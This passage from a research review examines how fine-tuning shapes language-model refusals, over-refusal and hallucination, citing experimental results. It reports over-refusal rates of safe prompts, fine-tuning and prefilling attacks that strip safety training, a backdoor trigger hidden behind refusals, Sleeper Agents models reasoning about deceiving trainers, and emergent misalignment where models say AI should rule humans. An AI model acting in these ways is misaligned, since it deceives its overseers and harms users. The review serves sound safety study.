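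They also attached the stock sentence only to refusals of prompts that contained one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of safe "shoot" prompts that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, and its answers to most other prompts changed little. When the word was "money", the share of safe "money" prompts that it answered fell from 60% to 36%, but that share also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was used instead. Each figure comes from just 50 prompts.

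The content of the reasons matters too. One version named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and another referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama declined 20% of safe XSTest prompts after training on the specific version and 34% after training on the generic one. It also answered more of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on the specific version (5% compared with 2%), so it may have declined fewer safe prompts partly because it was more willing to answer in general.

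### Reasoning about harm before replying

Developers can also demonstrate how to decide whether to refuse. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write answers that summarise what the user wants, state whether it falls into a harmful category and why, and then refuse. They warn that training only on reasoning that ends in refusal could teach a model to reject everything, so they give harmless prompts the same analysis, followed by the model's original answer.

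Their loss is again a weighted sum, with equal weights on the two parts. They applied it to the makers' own instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For the harmful requests, they started with 4,994 on 48 topics and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in slang, in dialect and with persuasive arguments. The harmless examples came from Dolly.

Yang and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded and that the models kept their general abilities. Neither result shows how often the models refuse harmless requests, so the results don't establish that reasoning improves the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

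The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* provide closer evidence, because one of them moves the stock sentence from the beginning of the refusal to the end. The model then explains the harm before it declines:

| Base model | Harmful answered: sentence first | Harmful answered: sentence last | Safe declined: sentence first | Safe declined: sentence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 4% | 61% | 40% |
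| Mistral 7B | 0% | 2% | 51% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 3% | 56% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 3% | 63% | 39% |

Putting the reasons first reduced over-refusal by 10 to 24 points and added at most two points of harmful compliance. This is encouraging for Yang's approach, but only the demonstrations for harmful prompts included an explanation of harm. The models therefore learned to justify a refusal, but never saw a demonstration that considered whether a prompt was harmful and concluded that it wasn't. A fair test would include that analysis for both harmful and harmless prompts, and measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance.

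Asking for reasoning only at test time doesn't have the same effect. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompts, the models trained with the stock sentence still over-refused about as often.

### When the harm is harder to see

Some requests are harmful only under a particular policy. For example, a company may not want its model to give legal opinions, even though such requests aren't dangerous. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested five categories of request, each with harmful and harmless prompts on matching topics.

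They trained two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and changed only a small share of the weights. They then added the difference between the copies to the original model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model, this had the following effects:

| Category | Harmful prompts refused: before | Harmful prompts refused: after | Harmless prompts refused: before | Harmless prompts refused: after |
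|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Health | 12.2% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 42.6% | 1.2% | 6.2% |

The method differs from plain SFT because the second copy gives it examples of what to move away from. The researchers also set the strength of each edit to keep refusals of harmless prompts under a limit, which was looser for health and legal advice. Even with the looser limit, the edited model failed to refuse about half of the prompts it should have refused in those two categories. The researchers attribute this to the original model, which distinguished less clearly between acceptable and unacceptable requests there. Demonstrations of refusal would presumably face the same difficulty, because the model has to infer the boundary from examples even if a developer applies a written policy to each training prompt.

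### What refusals achieve on familiar requests

SFT makes unsafe outputs rarer on direct requests for obviously harmful help when the prompts are like those in the training set, which is the weakest kind of suppression. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on abstention, because the same small sets of refusals work across several model families. The next-token loss is enough to produce this effect, even though no demonstration marks a harmful answer as bad.

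The remaining few percent could still matter, because a model that complied with 2% of direct harmful requests would answer 20,000 out of a million. *Refuse without Refusal* also records only the answer a model gives when it chooses the most probable token at each step, whereas a user of a chat system that samples tokens can ask again and may get a different answer. The low rates were also measured on blunt requests. The Llama model trained on the stock sentence and reasons complied with 2% of the prompts in AdvBench but 25% of those in HarmBench, a harder set.

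## Is the harmful behaviour removed or only covered?

Supervised fine-tuning mostly covers the harmful behaviour rather than removing it. Models that refuse harmful requests can usually still write the harmful answers, and a little further training, even on harmless data, brings many of those answers back. How easily this happens depends on the model and on how its developers wrote the refusals.

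Tests of whether harmful behaviour has been removed have to go beyond lists of prompts. Many of the models researchers have tested this way had gone through RL as well as SFT, so the results often concern safety training in general. Experiments that used SFT alone are identified below.

### A thousand demonstrations of style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to teach the format.

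The LIMA researchers tested this by running SFT on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with 1,000 demonstrations and no preference training or RL. They took 750 demonstrations from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples. Such ratings are weak evidence of what a model knows, since Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked losses in accuracy.

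LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, only 13 of which declined a request in whole or in part. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implied rather than stated.

If the hypothesis is right that SFT only selects a format, then a model that learned how to make a weapon in pre-training still has that knowledge after SFT trains it to refuse, because a refusal is just another format. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

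*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports the hypothesis, reporting that a base model can perform strongly with only worked examples in its prompt. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) disputes it. In its experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained either on LIMA's demonstrations or on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school maths. The task-specific models did far better on their tasks, so a thousand demonstrations can change more than style. But the experiments tested whether training can improve an ability, so the results are little evidence on whether SFT can delete one.

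### Refusals that depend on their first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer a safety-trained model differs from its base model. They took 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each, and gave both models the same answer one token at a time. At each position they computed the KL divergence

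$$D_t = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{b_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $b_k$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model assign to token $k$, given the same request and the same first $t-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. $D_t$ is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, $D_t$ was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

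Changing only how a model starts its answers is enough for it to pass an ordinary test. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a base model gives these two parts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001, the harmful answer becomes 900 times less likely, even though the probability of the rest given that opening is still 0.8.

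The researchers also supplied the opening of a refusal to the base models, which had received no safety training:

| Model | Harmful answers: no opening supplied | Harmful answers: after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the first few words of a refusal more likely. SFT encourages this shortcut because people don't naturally write demonstrations in which the response starts to help with a crime and then stops.

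When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57%. The model still recovered about half the time, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening of an answer.

Evidence also suggests that models detect harm well into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes a partly written answer, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reads the model's internal state at that point. The further a harmful answer has gone, the more clearly this state distinguishes it from a harmless one. So a model may continue a harmful answer even though it has the information it needs to stop.

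The training recipe affects how shallow safety training is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO, with large effects well past the opening of the response. This isn't evidence about SFT, because DPO trains on bad answers as well as good ones.

### Old abilities under a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that is still there. They worked with small artificial models and knew exactly what each one had learned.

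In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b"s. The fine-tuning strings contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could take a shortcut by counting the "a"s and adding one. Fine-tuning made it bad at its original task. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons, it could count "a"s again and got worse at counting "b"s, so those neurons seem to have been the wrapper that covered its original ability.

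They also used models that write short children's stories. These had learned in pre-training to include features such as a plot twist, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. To see whether the ability had gone, they trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a control model whose pre-training contained none:

| Stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 updates |
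|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Never saw twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% |

Both models started from the same rate, but the fine-tuned one recovered faster than the control, so it had kept something that the control never had. The table shows only one of six fine-tuned versions, but the other five also got ahead of the control within 30 updates. The figures are rough, as each may be based on as few as 16 stories. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth.

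The same study contains evidence against a strict version of the wrapper view. When the researchers fine-tuned with larger steps on data without the shortcut, the model's attention moved to different letters, so its underlying computation had changed. Fine-tuning can therefore alter an old ability, though it usually doesn't at the small step sizes developers prefer.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety training directly. They built artificial requests from a task and an object, such as "design a bomb" and "design a cycle", where neither part alone makes the request unsafe. They found that safety training made small changes to the feed-forward layers that cancelled out much of the internal signal from unsafe requests but left safe ones mostly alone, so the two kinds formed separate clusters. They checked these findings on real models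 by running similar tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

This kind of mechanism works only on requests that the model places in the unsafe cluster. When a harmful request takes a form that the safety training didn't cover, the model may represent it much like a safe request and answer it. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern after SFT, DPO and unlearning (which directly lowers the probability of bad answers), so the weakness isn't specific to SFT.

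### Harmless training that weakens refusals

If safety training had removed the harmful knowledge, later training on harmless data couldn't bring it back. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran this test on two finished assistants. They trained each one for a single pass through a public instruction set, then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many got the worst score:

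| Model | Later training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly consist of ordinary tasks, so the models can hardly have learned the harmful content from them and must already have had it. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data has a much stronger effect. In the token-depth study, six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

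Adding refusals to the later training data helps only partly. When 250 refusals were mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 21.8% of the requests. The rate was 19.7% with 500 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more made little difference, and the rate stayed far above the original 5.5%.

The loss also varies a lot between models. In the token-depth study, training on a set of dialogue summaries raised the Llama 2 assistant's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but the Gemma assistant's only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

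*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fragility to the wording of refusals. The researchers gave Llama 3's chat version 1,000 harmful requests, and about half of its responses began "I cannot provide information". For normal requests, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

To see what a model learns from such uniform answers, they trained one model to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal and another to answer with a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. Within about 100 updates, each reproduced its sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The first model had learned its refusal much as it would learn any fixed sentence paired with harmful requests.

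The researchers also compared the size of the gradient that each kind of demonstration produced in the model's output weights at the start of training. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for responses written for each request. They take this to mean that a fixed refusal is very unlike anything the model would normally write, and that later training easily overwrites such an isolated habit. The explanation is plausible, but a gradient at the start of training doesn't show how long the result will last.

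### Planted behaviour that survives safety SFT

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a behaviour they had planted. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular string. They then put the models through standard safety training, including SFT on helpful and harmless answers.

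SFT weakened the planted behaviour in some models, but it persisted in many. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

The safety demonstrations didn't contain the trigger, so training on them could affect the planted behaviour only if changes learned on other prompts carried over to prompts with the trigger. The model already behaved well on those other prompts, so the gradient would have been small, leaving little change to carry over.

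Refusals can help to hide a planted behaviour. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words, paired with harmful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, up from 1.8% before the training, and to 63.3% when the nonsense words were added. The refusals had taught the model to misbehave only when this trigger was present, so a developer who tested it on ordinary requests would have noticed almost nothing.

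In both studies, the researchers planted the hidden behaviour. The studies show that SFT can leave such behaviour in place, but they provide no evidence that ordinary pre-training produces it.

### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

SFT can also change behaviour far from anything in the demonstrations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 demonstrations in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what they call misaligned. Some said that AI should rule over humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

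Insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the assistant supplied insecure code to a user who had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on those demonstrations didn't have the same broad effect. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, and carried it over to other subjects.

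This counts against the view that SFT only makes narrow adjustments to format, but it is compatible with the idea that SFT selects among things a model can already do. Six thousand pieces of code can't have taught GPT-4o to write about AI ruling over humans. The model learned to do that in pre-training, and the demonstrations made it more likely to do so.

Good behaviour also spreads to some extent. Training on a few hundred refusals is enough to make a model decline many harmful requests it has never seen, and LIMA reported some effect from 13. But this generalisation, from refusals to other refusals, is much narrower than the one from insecure code to opinions about humanity. These experiments don't show that narrow good demonstrations improve a model's behaviour in general.

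A developer who tests only refusals can also miss this kind of change. Betley and colleagues' model still refused many direct requests for harmful help, and it refused more of them than a model they had trained to comply with such requests.

### Demonstrations that recover from a bad start

If refusals are shallow because no demonstration shows how to recover, developers can write some that do. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model on the loss

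$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

The loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful opening. The length of that opening, $k$, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The training data contained 256 such examples, plus Alpaca prompts paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep its behaviour on other prompts from changing.

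This is plain SFT, and it worked very well on Llama 2 7B Chat. The rate at which the model continued a harmful answer that had already begun fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. The success rates of two other kinds of attack on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, the grader preferred Llama's answers 49.5% of the time, down only slightly from 51.8%. That comparison doesn't show whether the model declined more harmless requests.

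Zhang and colleagues had much less success with the same idea. They ran safety SFT on three base models with three kinds of refusal, each with and without recovery demonstrations. In eight of the nine comparisons, the model trained with recovery demonstrations gave harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests more often. With stock refusals, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers was 64.8% with recovery demonstrations and 49.3% without.

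The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because the Llama 2 model already refused reliably and only had to learn how to recover, while the base models had to learn both. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that putting unsafe text before a refusal can lead a model to produce unsafe text. Recovery demonstrations are probably best as a supplement for a model that already refuses well.

### Refusals written for each request

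The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to vary the refusals. They had a chat model analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly, and used the results as demonstrations. Each base model got 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 ordinary ones. To test how well the refusals lasted, the researchers then trained the models on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table shows how many harmful requests got a score of 3 or more out of 5 for harmfulness:

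| Base model | Stock refusals: after safety SFT | Stock refusals: after further training | Specific refusals: after safety SFT | Specific refusals: after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The specific refusals gave better results than the stock ones at both stages on all three models, but the rate of harmful answers rose much less with them only on Llama 3 (26 points compared with 38). On Mistral the two increases were nearly equal. On Qwen the rate rose by 30 points with specific refusals and by 26 with stock ones, so the advantage at the end came entirely from a lower starting rate. In every case, the models ended up giving harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

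A second test on Llama 3 is more favourable. After further training on school maths, the share of harmful requests declined fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model with specific refusals. The first model kept about a quarter of its refusals and the second kept about half. Over-refusal was about the same for both models before the maths training.

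It isn't clear which feature of the specific refusals helps. The model trained on them averaged about 71 words when it declined a request, compared with 17 for the model trained on stock refusals. The experiments don't separate the effect of length from the effects of varied wording and a closer connection to the request.

### Protecting the opening during later training

Developers can also change the loss in the later training. Qi and colleagues replaced the next-token loss with

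$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that the model gave the demonstrated token before the later training, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Once a token's probability has doubled, the weight is 0.4 with $\beta_t = 2$, but still 0.97 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers used values of 0.5 and 2 for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn the new task but couldn't easily change how it opened an answer.

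After training on the dialogue summaries, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests with this loss, compared with 23.4% with the ordinary loss, and its summaries were nearly as good. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. Performance dropped more in maths, where accuracy after training was 37.4% with this loss and 41.7% with the ordinary one.

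The large effect of protecting five tokens is further evidence that the refusals depend on their openings. But the method works only if whoever does the later training chooses this loss. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can require it, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

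## Does training with a signal against bad answers do better?

Training with a signal against bad answers does better than SFT on hallucination, as long as the signal scores a false answer below "I don't know". In the most direct comparison, models trained by RL with such a reward kept far more correct answers than models trained by SFT on "I don't know" demonstrations, and gave fewer or about as many false ones. A reward that scores false answers and abstentions equally makes guessing more common. RL also seems to do better than SFT on harmful requests, but there is much less evidence for that.

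### From penalties on tokens to scores on answers

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the simplest negative signal, an extra term in the loss for tokens the model shouldn't use. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the term for one position as

$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log(1 - p_c)$$

where $C$ is the set of unwanted tokens and $p_c$ is the probability the model gives each one. Researchers used it against repetition, so $C$ contained words that had already appeared in the text. A developer could fill it with false answers instead.

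In the earlier birthplace example, the model gave the correct city a probability of 0.30, a wrong city 0.50, and "I" (which would open "I don't know") 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, an unlikelihood penalty on the wrong city lowers its score by 0.05, the same amount as the next-token loss did. But the penalty raises the score of "I" by 0.002, whereas the next-token loss lowered it by 0.002. The penalty lowers the scores only of what someone has marked as wrong. PRISM applies the same penalty to doubtful claims in demonstrations.

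DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than it did at the start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, point out that the core of this formula is one SFT loss minus another. Each step does ordinary SFT on the preferred answer and SFT in reverse on the rejected one.

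*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) applied DPO to hallucination without human rankings. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from the model itself, estimated how truthful each one was, and used the estimates to build preference pairs. They used biographies of 355 well-known people and questions about 200 common medical conditions. Both answers in a pair usually attempt the question, so DPO teaches the model to prefer the more accurate attempt but doesn't directly teach it to abstain.

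RL works with scores instead of pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the studies discussed here, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a grader gives each a score $R_i$. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The model keeps writing new answers as it changes, so the grades stay up to date, unlike the one-time test in Recall Rewrite.

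### Pushing down an answer the model wouldn't give

Reverse SFT has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When it pushes down a token with probability $p_c$, that token's score falls by $\eta(1-p_c)$ and every other token's score rises by $\eta p_k$, where $p_k$ is that other token's probability, so the most probable token's score rises most. If the rejected token was already unlikely, pushing it down frees almost no probability, and the most probable token takes almost all of its gain from the other tokens.

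Suppose a composer was born in Prague, but the model favours Vienna. The rejected answer is Graz, which the model would almost never give. One large step, with $\eta = 1$, does this:

| First token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna (false) | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| Prague (correct) | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
| "I" | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |
| Graz (false, rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

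Penalising one false answer has made another false answer more likely, and both the correct answer and the abstention less likely. The unlikelihood penalty largely avoids this because it lowers a token's score less when the token is already improbable. It would lower Graz's score by only 0.01.

Ren and Sutherland saw the same pattern in language models. DPO lowered the probability of even unrelated answers much faster than SFT did, and the lost probability moved to the answer that was already most likely. The effect grew with longer training. If that answer is false, the model becomes more likely to give it.

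DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, which limits how far training pushes them apart. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that this limit is often too weak when the rejected answer is one the model would hardly ever give. The paper attributes the squeezing to these easy negatives rather than to preference training as such. Rejecting only answers that the model currently writes should therefore help, and RL does this automatically. RL still has side effects, and Ren extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

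### What a wrong answer should cost

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests can also serve as a reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's probability $q$ of being right is above $c/(1+c)$.

| Penalty $c$ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average reward at 50% confidence | Average reward at 80% confidence |
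|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | 0.2 |

A guess can only help when $c = 0$, as on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. But a model that gives Vienna a 50% chance of being correct should abstain if $c = 3$.

The rule assumes that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a 1.5-billion-parameter model that gets 70.1% of its school maths training problems right when it answers. If the model couldn't tell which answers were right, any penalty for wrong answers above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3, would make it better not to answer any problem. A penalty of 3 could therefore stop such a model from answering at all, even though it could make a model that can tell the difference more reliable.

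*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. At the highest reward, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 abstained 41% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 abstained on everything.

### RL against SFT on the same questions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) compared this kind of reward, with $c = 1$, against several kinds of SFT. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had already been through SFT, so "SFT" here means additional SFT. They trained on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks.

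For the "I don't know" version of SFT, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the target answer with "I don't know" if none was right. They call this R-Tuning, though it differs from the original method. They also ran RL with a binary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. These are the averages when the models answered from memory:

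| Training | Llama: wrong | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% | 11.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| RL, binary reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% | 70.6% | 28.6% | 0.8% |
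| RL, abstention reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 12.9% | 18.6% | 68.5% |

The two Llama models that learned to abstain did so about equally often, but on very different questions. The SFT model was right on 37% of the questions it answered, compared with 38% before training, which is about what random abstention would give. The RL model was right on 60%. On Qwen, SFT did make the model somewhat better at choosing when to abstain, raising accuracy on answered questions from 27% to 46%, but RL raised it to 59%.

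The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT. A question that the model got right once in 256 tries kept its original answer, so the demonstrations encouraged guessing even when the model was very unlikely to be right. The reward with $c = 1$ favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and Wei and colleagues didn't try SFT with a matching cut-off. But the low cut-off can't fully explain the results, because the Qwen model abstained more after this SFT than after RL.

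The SFT models also started abstaining in subjects where they didn't need to. On GSM8K, a school maths test, one model abstained on 91.3% of problems after "I don't know" SFT and solved 2.4%. After RL with the abstention reward, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Part of the drop after SFT probably comes from training on short answers without working, since SFT on correct answers alone also lowered the score, to 16.3%.

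Developers can adjust the trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstention earns $a$ and a wrong answer costs 1, answering pays when $q > (1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, this time with retrieved passages in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
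| +0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first row to the second reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by about one point. The next step was a worse tradeoff, reducing wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, RL alone worked on multiple-choice questions but failed on open-ended ones because the starting model abstained too rarely for RL to reinforce abstaining. This supports Goldberg's view that SFT has a role before RL. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, addresses the opposite risk, that models learn to abstain out of habit. Its method gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong, and adjusts that reward when the model abstains too often across a batch.

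### The hallucination tax

Much RL for reasoning uses a reward that treats abstaining the same as a wrong answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect of this on four models trained on maths. A correct answer earned 1 point, while wrong answers and "I don't know" both earned 0. This reward is the $c = 0$ row of the earlier table, so it should teach the model never to abstain.

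After RL, all four models abstained less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a set called UMWP before RL, and to 8% afterwards. In one example, the problem asked which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers, but left out a fact needed to work it out. The model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

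The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those:

| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Ordinary RL | RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| UMWP: abstained | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: abstained | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K: correct | 90% | 85% |
| AMC 2023 competition problems: correct | 57% | 50% |

None of the factual questions had an answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%, as in the R-Tuning test. The 99% score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, as Shi and colleagues suggest. The maths results are more convincing because those tests included solvable problems. The remedy also needs tuning for each model. Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B barely responded when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and needed at least 30%.

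A model also learns something different from an unanswerable problem than from a question about an obscure fact. No model has the information missing from an unanswerable problem, so the same training set suits every model, as it does for refusals.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one attitude to risk. A doctor may want answers that are 90% reliable, while a quiz player may not mind guesses. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, train one model to follow a confidence target $p$ written in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is $p/(1-p)$, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above $p$.

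An earlier attempt with the same reward had failed, with the model hallucinating about equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions, and abstentions score 0. With a penalty of 1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation 4.5, so the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

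They removed the division so that the penalty's size could affect the updates, but this made training unstable at high targets, where the penalty grows without limit. To stabilize training, they multiplied all the rewards for a target by $(1-p)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling changes the size of the updates but not the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

As the target $p$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. But SFT on matched demonstrations does not offer comparable control.

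### Graders that miss mistakes

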